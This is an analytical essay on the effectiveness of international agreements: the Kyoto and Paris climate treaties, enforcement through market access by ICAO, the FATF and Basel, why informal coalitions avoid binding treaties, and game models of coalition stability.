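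Early statistical studies compared countries with and without targets, before and after Kyoto, and found that targets reduced emissions by 7 to 10%. In *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015), Almer and Winkler argued that this result was spurious. Emissions in most countries without targets had been growing much faster even before Kyoto, so such a comparison would count an existing difference as an effect of the treaty.

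Their alternative was the synthetic control method. For each of 15 Western countries with targets, they built an artificial twin from regions without targets:

effect = the country's emissions − weighted average of the other regions' emissions.

Almer and Winkler chose the weights so that the twin's emissions, income and growth before the treaty resembled the real country's. For example, if a mix of 60% Ohio and 40% Oregon closely tracked Dutch emissions until 2002, and Dutch emissions then fell to 97 while the mix stayed at 100, the estimated effect would be −3%. They preferred American states because, unlike most developing countries, the states were rich, had similar earlier trends and could not sell credits to Kyoto members. They found no significant and lasting effect in any of the 15 countries, whether they dated the treaty from its adoption, each country's ratification or the year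 before its entry into force. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of an effect.

Two years later, Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, reached the opposite conclusion. She used a generalised version of the method that handles all the treated countries together. It uses countries without targets to estimate how shared influences, such as world recessions, changed over time. It then estimates how strongly each Kyoto country responded to those influences before the treaty, and projects its later emissions from that. Actual emissions in the ratifying countries were about 7% below this "No-Kyoto" projection.

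The two results are less contradictory than they look. If the forecast for a single country is typically off by 10%, nobody can reliably detect a 7% effect in that country. Averaging 25 such countries would reduce the error to 2%, small enough to detect a 7% effect, if their errors were independent. But they probably aren't. For example, if factories moved from Europe to China in those years, emissions would fall in many Kyoto countries at once, and researchers who pooled the countries could mistake this for an effect of the treaty. American states are also an imperfect comparison, because cheap shale gas began to reduce their emissions near the end of the period. Winkler says in Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn’t successful* that there will never be a definitive answer, but that any reductions were minimal.

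The European Union's carbon market provides some evidence in Kyoto's favour. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimated that the market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tons between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of emissions. This was almost half the cut EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The EU set up the market largely to meet its Kyoto target, but companies that exceeded their permits faced fines under European law. So Kyoto probably had some effect in Europe, mostly through EU law, which was much stronger than the treaty's own legal system.

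Even the 7% estimate implies a cut of less than 2% in world emissions, because the countries that kept their targets produced roughly a quarter of the global total by the end of the first period.

### Paris: binding procedures, self-set targets

The Paris Agreement is also a binding treaty, but it lets governments choose their own targets. Each party must prepare a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, submit a new one every five years, and report regularly on its emissions and progress. It must also take domestic measures aimed at achieving its plan. A state that submits no plan breaches the treaty, but one that plans to cut emissions by 30% and manages only 10% does not automatically breach it, because the treaty does not require states to meet their targets.

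Negotiators chose the wording of the Paris Agreement with care. Hours before it was adopted, American officials found a sentence saying that rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", because a binding duty to cut emissions might have required a Senate vote, which they expected to lose. A committee reviews failures to comply, but the treaty requires it to be "non-punitive". The agreement therefore relies on publicity and the expectation that each country's new plan will go further than its last.

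The Paris goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. *The Emissions Gap Report 2015*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), found that the first of these plans were consistent with warming of about 3 to 3.5°C by 2100, if rich countries provided the help that some of the plans depended on. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* put the figure for newer plans at 2.3 to 2.5°C. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) says that UNEP's latest report, from October 2026, raises it to 2.6°C and projects 2.8°C if governments only continue their current policies. UNEP now considers a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable.

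Even perfect compliance with the plans would lower projected warming only from 2.8 to 2.6°C. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the new plans would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. The lowest path that would still return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45% cut.

### How much credit does Paris deserve?

The fall from 3–3.5°C to 2.6°C is an upper limit, probably a generous one, on what Paris might have achieved so far. Both figures are based on governments' promises, and some of the fall reflects changes in method. UNEP attributed a third of the improvement between its 2024 and 2025 projections to such changes. Solar and wind power also grew faster than even optimistic forecasts. Their costs had been falling for years before 2015, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories. Paris may have encouraged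 governments to buy more solar and wind power, but nobody has measured how much more.

Emissions themselves give less reason for optimism. They grew by 0.8% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. But they reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. In 2015 UNEP expected about 60 billion in 2030 under the policies of the time, and 54 to 56 billion if governments kept their first pledges. UNEP has since revised its estimates, so the comparison is rough, but the world seems closer to the path without the pledges. The lower warming projections therefore depend heavily on future cuts.

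A statistical model by Jiang, Shi and Raftery separates the causes. It treats each country's emissions as a product:

emissions = population × GDP per person × carbon emitted per unit of GDP.

If population grows by 1%, income per person grows by 2%, and carbon per unit of GDP falls by 2%, emissions still rise by about 1%. This is roughly what happened after 2015, according to *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*, an explainer from Britain's Royal Statistical Society. Carbon per unit of GDP fell substantially, but economic growth more than cancelled the gain. With the new data, the study's median projection of warming by 2100 fell from 2.6 to 2.4°C, and the chance of more than 3°C fell from 26% to 9%. Another post on the study, also called *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, gives the earlier projection as 2.8°C, which would double the improvement.

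This model compares the world before and after Paris, so it doesn't isolate the agreement's effect. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that carbon per unit of GDP fell no faster in the eight years after Paris than in the eight before. If so, the improvement might be the continuation of an older trend. But a trend can get harder to sustain as countries use up the cheapest cuts, so an unchanged rate doesn't prove that Paris had no effect.

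More direct tests are weak. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025) found no significant fall in emissions after 2015 in 106 middle-income countries. It could not separate the agreement's effect from that of anything else that changed that year, and its model also implies that using more energy lowers emissions in the long run, which is a reason to distrust it. For *The Paris Agreement at ten years*, the OECD asked officials and climate experts to imagine a world without the agreement. Of those asked, 76 to 79% agreed that it had strengthened national targets, and 68 to 76% that it had lowered emissions. These are opinions, some from officials whose job is to carry out the agreement. Paris has probably lowered emissions somewhat, but no study has shown by how much.

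### A court opinion and an American exit

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on what climate law requires, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges unanimously found that the Paris Agreement limits governments' discretion over their national climate plans. Each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing to the 1.5°C goal, and the government must make a serious effort to carry it out. The Court also found that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. A state that breaches these duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and, where a sufficient causal link exists, pay compensation.

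The advisory opinion is not itself binding, but it interprets duties that are, and lawyers can cite it in national courts. It makes the Paris targets somewhat less voluntary than intended. However, it sets no numerical target for any country, and there is no sign yet that it has changed emissions.

The United States is leaving the climate treaties. It first left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments commission reviews of climate science. The withdrawal from the convention is due to take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a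 later president who wanted to return would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

Anne Olhoff, the lead author of UNEP's report, told Borenstein that the change in American policy will probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100. This figure measures the effect of the policy change, not of leaving the Paris Agreement. A government that wanted to expand coal power could have done much the same while staying in the agreement, since it was free to set a weaker target and miss it.

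### Was it the design or the problem?

CFCs were easier to restrict than fossil fuels. In the 1980s about twenty companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes, and in 1986 it endorsed international limits. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and many governments depend on them for income.

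The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. Montreal would cost about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Kyoto would cost $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. On those numbers, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same, so it had little need of a treaty to make it act. The Kyoto estimate is old and leaves out much of the damage that scientists now expect, but the gap between the protocols is too large for better estimates to close completely.

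Circumstances explain only part of the protocol's success, because the protocol changed some of them. Around 1980, DuPont stopped expecting regulation and largely ended its research on substitutes, since nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. The prospect of binding limits created a market for substitutes. Electronics companies, which had called CFC solvents irreplaceable, found cheaper ways to clean circuit boards or stopped needing to clean them.

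Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, helps separate the two explanations. It came under the same protocol, with the same trade restrictions and Fund, but farmers had no equally good substitute. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, except for critical uses, and American strawberry growers kept obtaining exemptions until 2016. The protocol still greatly reduced its use, but more slowly and with more exceptions. HFCs allow a different comparison, of the same gases under two treaties. Kyoto covered HFCs but gave no country a specific limit on them, while Montreal's members agreed on a timetable for almost the whole world. However, HFCs have few producers and available substitutes, so this success does not prove that Montreal's methods would work on coal.

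The most likely explanation is that cheap substitutes made a deep agreement possible, while the Fund and the trade restrictions made it nearly universal. The evidence covers only a handful of chemicals and two groups of treaties, which is too little to show how much each factor contributed.

### What the two camps infer about binding targets

One camp concludes that binding targets work if a treaty also penalizes countries that stay out or leave. The economist Scott Barrett argued soon after Kyoto that it did little to deter countries from staying out or failing to comply, and Canada's exit bore this out. Economists in this camp want climate agreements to copy Montreal's restrictions on trade with non-members. Maamoun's result partly supports them because it suggests Kyoto's targets reduced emissions in the countries that accepted them.

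The other camp thinks binding targets were the mistake. Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner, quoted by Almer and Winkler, wrote in 2007 that Kyoto's structure, borrowed from treaties on CFCs, sulphur and nuclear weapons, "was always the wrong tool for the nature of the job". On this view, governments will either reject binding limits on something as central as energy or accept only limits they expect to meet anyway. Those in this camp would rather let each country set its own target, get nearly all of them to join, and rely on publicity and cheaper technology. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* defends Paris along these lines, crediting it with national reforms that would not otherwise have happened, though "not nearly fast enough".

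Each camp has good evidence against the other's solution. Kyoto's legally binding targets did not keep Canada in the treaty or get the United States to join. Negotiators made the Paris targets non-binding partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but a later president could also withdraw without one.

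## How do aviation and finance bodies get their standards followed?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision all depend on the risk that a country will lose something it needs if it ignores their standards. This pressure works without a court or the UN Security Council. If a country neglects aviation safety, other governments can stop its airlines from landing, and if its rules on money laundering are weak, foreign banks may avoid its banks. Canada faced no comparable loss when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

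### Aviation standards and the right to opt out

The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Its Council of 36 states adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and runways. A standard needs two-thirds of the Council's votes. It then takes effect unless a majority of member states object, so no state has to ratify it.

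Under article 38 of the convention, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must immediately tell ICAO how its practice differs. If ICAO amends a standard and a state does not change its rules to match, the state has 60 days to give notice. The standards bind by default, but a government can opt out of almost any of them by giving notice.

Filing a difference does not oblige other countries to accept it. ICAO's standards bar pilots over 65 from flying airliners on international routes. A government may let a 67-year-old captain fly passengers at home, but other countries can keep that captain out of their airspace. Similarly, states have to recognise one another's aircraft certificates only if the rules under which they were issued meet ICAO's minimum standards.

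Many governments do not use article 38 properly. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that only a little over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and reporting differences. A state that has filed no differences may be following every standard or may never have checked.

### Audits and bans

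ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999, and had reached 187 of them by the end of 2024. As ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, it audits governments, not airlines or airports. In the latest period its auditors worked from a list of 790 questions, such as whether a state has enough trained inspectors, and skipped those that did not apply. The score is

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

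A state with 500 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 71%. Every question counts equally, so a missing procedure for updating regulations lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines.

Among the 159 states that ICAO has tracked since 2014, the average audit score rose from 62.5% to 68.7% in ten years. Scores for laws, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, but scores for licensing, surveillance and fixing known problems, which are closer to actual flight operations, rose by only 3.7. Between one audit and the next, scores rose in 50 cases and fell in 39.

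The published scores contain some errors. Bills (2025), in *Surfing ICAO's USOAP CMA online database*, tracked the accident-investigation scores of twelve countries and found unexplained changes in eight. The Dutch score fell from 72.7% to 6.9% and later returned to 68.6%, although the database always gave 2008 as the year of the last audit. ICAO's public database does not keep old scores, so Bills could show these changes only because he had printed the earlier scores. These problems affect one of eight audit areas, but they are a reason not to read much into small score changes.

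ICAO cannot ground an airline. If auditors find that a government is creating an immediate risk by letting an operator fly without meeting minimum standards, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". According to its *Safety Audit Results*, ICAO shares the details with all its members so that they can act.

The strongest responses come from the United States and the European Union, which make their own judgements using ICAO's standards. The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, before ICAO began its audits. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American officials have chosen countries to visit by scoring risk factors such as past inspection results and airlines' finances. Airlines from a country with a failing grade cannot add flights to the United States.

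The EU goes further and bans airlines. It can ban every airline from a country whose authorities fail to oversee safety, even airlines that do not fly to Europe. In June 2026 its ban list contained 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*.

Thailand shows how audits and restrictions combine. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. The Thai government set up a new aviation authority the same year and required its international airlines to recertify. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, and the United States restored the rating in 2025. The government had known about many of the weaknesses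 for years, so the speed of the reform suggests that the restrictions mattered.

The pressure was much slower to work in Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines were on the first EU list in 2006 and came off only in June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the authorities had recently suspended five airlines' certificates to help end the ban, leaving seven active. Kyrgyz airlines could still fly to Russia and other countries during the ban. The European Commission says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight, but it runs the list, and testing its claim would require a comparison with similar countries that it did not scrutinise.

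### Have the audits made flying safer?

Flying has become much safer since 1999. ICAO calculated how many fatal accidents there would have been as traffic grew if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level recorded between 1975 and 1999. The actual number was far lower. ICAO credits its audits along with other causes, including better technology. The calculation cannot separate their effects, and cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground would have saved lives even without the audits.

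Fatal accidents are now so rare that a single year's figures are a poor measure of the underlying risk. ICAO counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. If fatal accidents averaged seven a year, chance alone would put the count between two and twelve in more than 95% of years, so the fall from ten to four could easily be luck.

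Comparisons between countries are more informative. Voss (2007), then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, described an ICAO analysis that found a very strong link between weak oversight and accident rates across regions. In a master's thesis, Spence (2013) found that countries complying more closely with ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, again found a relationship with compliance, but also with GDP and population.

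Richer countries can afford both good inspectors and newer aircraft, so a study has to allow for wealth. A competent, honest civil service is harder to allow for, and it would both improve audit scores and make airlines more careful. Selection also affects comparisons based on airlines' own audits. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines on its audit registry and 2.55 for others. Careful airlines are more likely to seek an audit, so some of that gap probably existed before the audits.

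The evidence that restrictions can push governments to improve oversight is fairly good, though it comes from a few cases. Better oversight probably prevents some accidents, but nobody has measured how many of the lives saved since 1999 are due to ICAO. The EU's bans can also protect European passengers by keeping a banned country's aircraft away, even if nothing changes in that country.

### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

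The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, initially for one year. It now has about 40 members, and most other countries have accepted its standards through nine regional bodies. The FATF has no founding treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are not binding. Under the Recommendations, governments should criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

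The FATF checks countries through "mutual evaluations", in which officials from some countries review others:

1. A team of experts compares the country's laws with the Recommendations, using a handbook of nearly 200 pages.
2. The team visits the country to judge whether the laws work in practice, for instance whether prosecutors bring cases.
3. The government comments on a draft, the FATF's members debate it, and the FATF publishes the final report. Each country goes through this roughly once a decade.
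4. A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If it still falls short, its government agrees to an action plan and the FATF puts the country on its "grey list".
5. The country leaves the list once it has completed the plan and another team has visited to confirm it. If the problems are serious and the government does not cooperate, the FATF can move the country to its blacklist and ask other states to restrict business with it. Up to 2024 it had asked for such restrictions only against Iran and North Korea.

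Any legal penalty comes from national or EU law. European banks, for example, must run extra checks on business with countries on an EU list that largely follows the FATF's. Banks may also choose to avoid a listed country because the checks cost money and a mistake can bring a large fine.

### Does listing move money?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that the lists work because of this market pressure. She found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Using a statistical model and bank data from 2010 to 2015, she estimated that listing cut a country's cross-border bank liabilities by about 14%, more than the median fall of about 10% during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

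Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned this explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. In later work they reran Morse's model and noticed that gaps in the economic data had reduced the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. Leaving out the variables with gaps let them compare all 47 with 88 countries that were never listed. The estimated fall shrank to 2–3% and was not statistically significant. They also found no significant drop in foreign direct investment, World Bank aid or portfolio investment (purchases of shares and bonds).

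They attribute this to banks having better information. A bank may have to consult dozens of official lists, many of which conflict, and it can buy up-to-date risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. By comparison, a bank can learn little from a list of countries about whether a particular customer is a criminal.

By contrast, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The studies are hard to reconcile because they use different countries, years and kinds of money. Some may also start measuring too late, since banks can read a bad evaluation before the FATF lists the country. The average financial harm is therefore uncertain, and Morse's 14% looks too high as an estimate for all listed countries.

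The claim that listing changes laws is more convincing, because it requires only that governments believe listing will hurt them. Many clearly do, since they hire consultants to prepare for evaluations, and one official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting was like "a gun to the head". The FATF therefore has considerable influence even if its lists do less damage than governments expect.

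### Laws on paper and harm to charities

Countries have been better at passing laws against money laundering than at enforcing them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the countries it had assessed were doing poorly or only moderately well at making banks and other businesses prevent laundering. In ICAO's audits, laws and staffing also improved faster than surveillance.

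Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms follow the FATF's standards in practice. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would stay hidden. Under the standards, the firms should have asked for proof of identity. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper documents, and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to reform, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

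There is little evidence that anti-money-laundering rules have greatly reduced crime. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. This is a rough guide, because criminals hide their income and the estimate doesn't count crimes the rules deterred, but a system that worked well should probably catch more.

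Enforcing the standards often harms people who have done nothing wrong. Most listed countries are developing ones. Banks that find checks too expensive may close the accounts of whole groups of customers, including migrants sending money home. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers. Some governments have also used the standards as an excuse to control their critics. A 2020 Turkish law, officially passed to meet the FATF's requirements, let the interior ministry suspend charity officials. The FATF put Turkey on the grey list the next year anyway and told it not to disrupt legitimate charities.

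The FATF has responded to some of this criticism. It has narrowed its recommendation on charities to those at risk of abuse for terrorist financing, and in 2024 it changed its criteria so that it would list fewer of the poorest countries. It is too early to say how much this will help.

### Basel's capital rules

The central banks of a group of rich countries founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank caused losses abroad. Its standards have no legal force until members put them into national law. The best known sets how much capital a bank needs, meaning money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses:

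capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

The first Basel accord, of 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 million in company loans, which counted in full, and $100 million in safe government bonds, which counted as zero, needed $8 million in capital. Later versions let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. If a bank's model put the risk-weighted value of the same assets at $60 million, the bank would need $4.8 million. The latest reform, agreed in 2017, sets a floor at 72.5% of the standard calculation, which would raise the requirement to $5.8 million.

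Concern about market access helped create the first Basel accord. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint capital standard, and other countries feared that the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks had relatively little capital, soon joined the talks. Many countries without a seat on the Basel Committee now follow its standards too, partly because foreign regulators check how a bank is supervised at home before letting it open a branch. In case studies of developing countries, Emily Jones and colleagues found that regulators sometimes adopted Basel rules to reassure foreigners and then did not enforce them.

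The Basel Committee publishes grades for how closely its members' laws match its standards. All members adopted the basic capital rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, but not always faithfully. In 2014 the committee gave the EU its second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU had exempted some derivatives trades from capital charges. European banks did not lose access to any major market as a result.

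Members have been slower to adopt the 2017 reform, which was due in January 2022 until the pandemic pushed the deadline to January 2023. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, announced a much weaker one in 2024 after fierce opposition from banks, and had adopted neither by the end of 2025. The EU applied most of the reform in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks to 2027. Britain also moved its start date to 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. Each government feared that stricter rules would put its banks at a disadvantage, and none threatened to shut out banks from countries that delayed.

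Large banks' ratio of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. Regulators and investors would have demanded some of that increase after the financial crisis even without the Basel standards. More capital also doesn't guarantee survival, as Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until it collapsed in 2023.

### When losing access is a real threat

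In all three fields, standards are most effective against an outsider that needs something the members control, such as landing rights, foreign payments or a branch in London. Ports that refuse substandard ships and the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members work in the same way. The condition for keeping a promise, p × c ≥ g, applies here too. Suppose proper airline inspections would cost a government $20 million a year more than it wants to spend. A 50% chance of a ban costing the country $100 million a year is an expected loss of $50 million, which is enough to change the government's mind. If the country's airlines earn only $10 million a year abroad, even a certain ban would not be enough.

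The threat of losing access is weak against the countries that control it. Nobody could credibly threaten to cut the United States off from a financial system that runs largely on dollars. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in 2025 the government exempted American companies from it.

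The threat of losing access is also weak against countries that have already lost it. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions closed much of the world to Russian airlines and required foreign owners to take back their leased planes. Russia re-registered hundreds of those planes at home without the owners' consent, in conflict with ICAO's rules. ICAO declared a significant safety concern and the EU banned 22 Russian airlines, but they could still fly across Russia's large territory and to friendly countries.

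This kind of enforcement doesn't work when states can make and use a technology without outsiders' cooperation. An airline needs permission to land abroad, but a government making nerve agent for its own army doesn't need comparable permission from other states. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on models for governing AI, considers ICAO's way of setting standards to be relevant to AI. Making market access depend on compliance could give such standards force against a company that sells AI services abroad or relies on foreign chips. It would do little against a government running its own model on computers it already has, or against anyone using a model they have already downloaded.

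## Why do coalitions of founding members so often stay non-binding?

The FATF and the Basel Committee work without a founding treaty. According to *The new terrain of global governance*, a dataset of states' membership in such bodies, about a third of the international organisations now operating began with a non-binding document.

*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) used a stricter definition, counting only groups of at least three states whose senior officials meet repeatedly without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. It found 149 created since 1815. Their number has grown quickly since the 1980s, while the number of formal organisations levelled off in the 1990s.

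Of these 149 groups, 130 still existed in some form in 2017, but only 15 had adopted a treaty. The count of 15 may be too high, because two of Vabulas and Snidal's examples, the Arctic Council and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, still rest on political declarations. Groups that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average to do so. The 130 figure probably overstates the survival rate, since groups that met twice and faded away leave few records.

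### Why governments avoid a legal duty

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scholars who devised the scale of obligation, precision and delegation, asked in 2000 why states so often choose "soft" law, which is weak on at least one of the three. Hard law makes promises more believable and gives states a settled way to resolve disputes, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts what a government can do later. States can reduce these drawbacks by weakening whichever dimension troubles them most. A non-binding text with exact rules may therefore be what the states wanted rather than a failed treaty.

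The loss of sovereignty worries governments most in security matters. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32% of informal groups deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal organisations. Governments want to keep their freedom of action in this field and to talk without leaving records that a smuggler or a rival could use. The percentages don't show which motive matters more. States sometimes accept binding promises on security when they badly need to rely on one another, as NATO's members did in 1949.

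A binding rule can also leave the group worse off even when it prevents some breaches, because the remaining breaches can set off retaliation. Suppose a breach does 10 units of harm, and making the rule binding cuts the chance of a breach from 30% to 20%. If a breach of the binding rule also leads to retaliation that destroys another 8 units of trade and goodwill, the expected loss rises from 3 units (30% of 10) to 3.6 (20% of 18).

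Uncertainty about how a technology will change is another reason to avoid binding commitments. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) examines how this uncertainty affects the choice of how long a climate agreement should last. If the agreement is short, countries invest too little in clean energy, because those that have already built wind farms will face demands for deeper cuts in the next round of talks. If it is long, governments must set limits for decades they can't foresee. A non-binding text is easier to revise, which appeals to governments dealing with missiles or artificial intelligence. But uncertainty doesn't rule out a treaty, since members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without a new round of ratification.

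Some governments avoid treaties because they expect to lose a vote at home, while a political declaration needs no approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes too few. American presidents can make some binding agreements without that vote, and the great majority of the country's international agreements take this form. But these agreements usually need existing legal authority, which a president may lack for a new technology or a costly promise.

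When states draft by consensus, the least willing one can veto any duty it dislikes. Suppose nine of ten states would accept a legal duty to halve their exports of some device, but the tenth would accept a duty to cut them by only 5%. If the tenth would accept halving them as a non-binding goal, the ten must choose between a binding 5% cut and a non-binding 50% cut. Barrett warns in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that full membership can hide this problem. Even when every state joins a treaty written by consensus, free riding takes the form of every member doing too little.

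When a great power stays out of an agreement, the other states have a reason to avoid binding themselves, especially if their restraint would give that power a market or a military advantage. They may still accept binding rules, as more than 120 states did in 1997 when they signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. But in 2025, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Moscow.

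Governments are also reluctant to make a demanding promise when they can't check whether their rivals are keeping it. This doesn't always prevent a binding agreement either. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is binding even though it has no inspectors.

States often disagree about how much these concerns matter, and Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that power helps decide whose preference wins. In *Soft governance*, Roger also challenges the common view that states choose informal bodies as the efficient answer to a shared problem. If this is right, a body may lack a treaty simply because its strongest member didn't want one.

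### A game with 100 states

A binding treaty would often do less for its founders than they might hope, and a simple game associated with the economist Scott Barrett shows why. In the version in Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), states first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, and the outsiders decide separately.

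Imagine 100 identical states that can each cut some form of pollution. Acting costs a state 1 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. If k states act, the payoffs are:

a state that acts: 0.3 × k − 1

a state that does not: 0.3 × k.

A state that acts alone loses 0.7, so none does. If all 100 acted, each would gain 29.

| States acting | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
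|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 29 | No outsiders |

Only a coalition of four is stable. A state gets 0.5 as the fifth member but 1.2 if it stays out and lets the other four act, so a fifth state would not join, and any member of a coalition of five would gain by leaving. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would each lose 0.1 by acting and would therefore stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. Each of the four would still rather be an outsider if another state took its place.

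Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, gives the general rule that the stable number of members is 1 divided by the benefit each state gets per unit of cost, rounded up. Here the benefit is 0.3, so the stable number is 4. Each state that acts gives all 100 states a benefit of 0.3 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 29. Four states therefore produce 116 of a possible 2,900, or 4%.

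Larger coalitions are stable when there is less to gain. If each act gave every state only 0.011, the coalition would have 91 members, but full cooperation would be worth just 10 to the whole world. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that full cooperation can fail with as few as three countries on some problems but can be sustained by 200 on others.

A penalty on outsiders can make full membership stable. When 99 states are acting, the last one gets 29 if it joins and 29.7 if it doesn't. The difference of 0.7 is the cost of acting minus the state's own share of the benefit, and it is the same however many others act. A penalty of 0.7 is therefore enough to cancel the advantage of staying out. With a higher penalty, every state strictly prefers to join, so no state incurs it.

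A binding treaty with no penalty would not change the payoffs, and a state could avoid the legal duty by not joining. Founders who can't agree on a penalty therefore lose little, in this model, by leaving out the duty as well.

### Why penalties are hard to arrange

The effect of a penalty often depends on how many states impose it. If each member restricts trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.01 as a result, an outsider facing 70 members loses 0.7, which is enough to cancel the advantage of staying out. States are therefore better off outside until membership passes 70, after which they all join. The founders need a way to get past that number, for example by agreeing that the treaty will take effect only once enough states have joined.

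Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory. In some groups, one player's vote was enough to link trade to the supply of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. In others, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it. Players were more likely to try the link when one vote was enough, but less likely to get everybody to cooperate. The groups that needed a majority did better overall.

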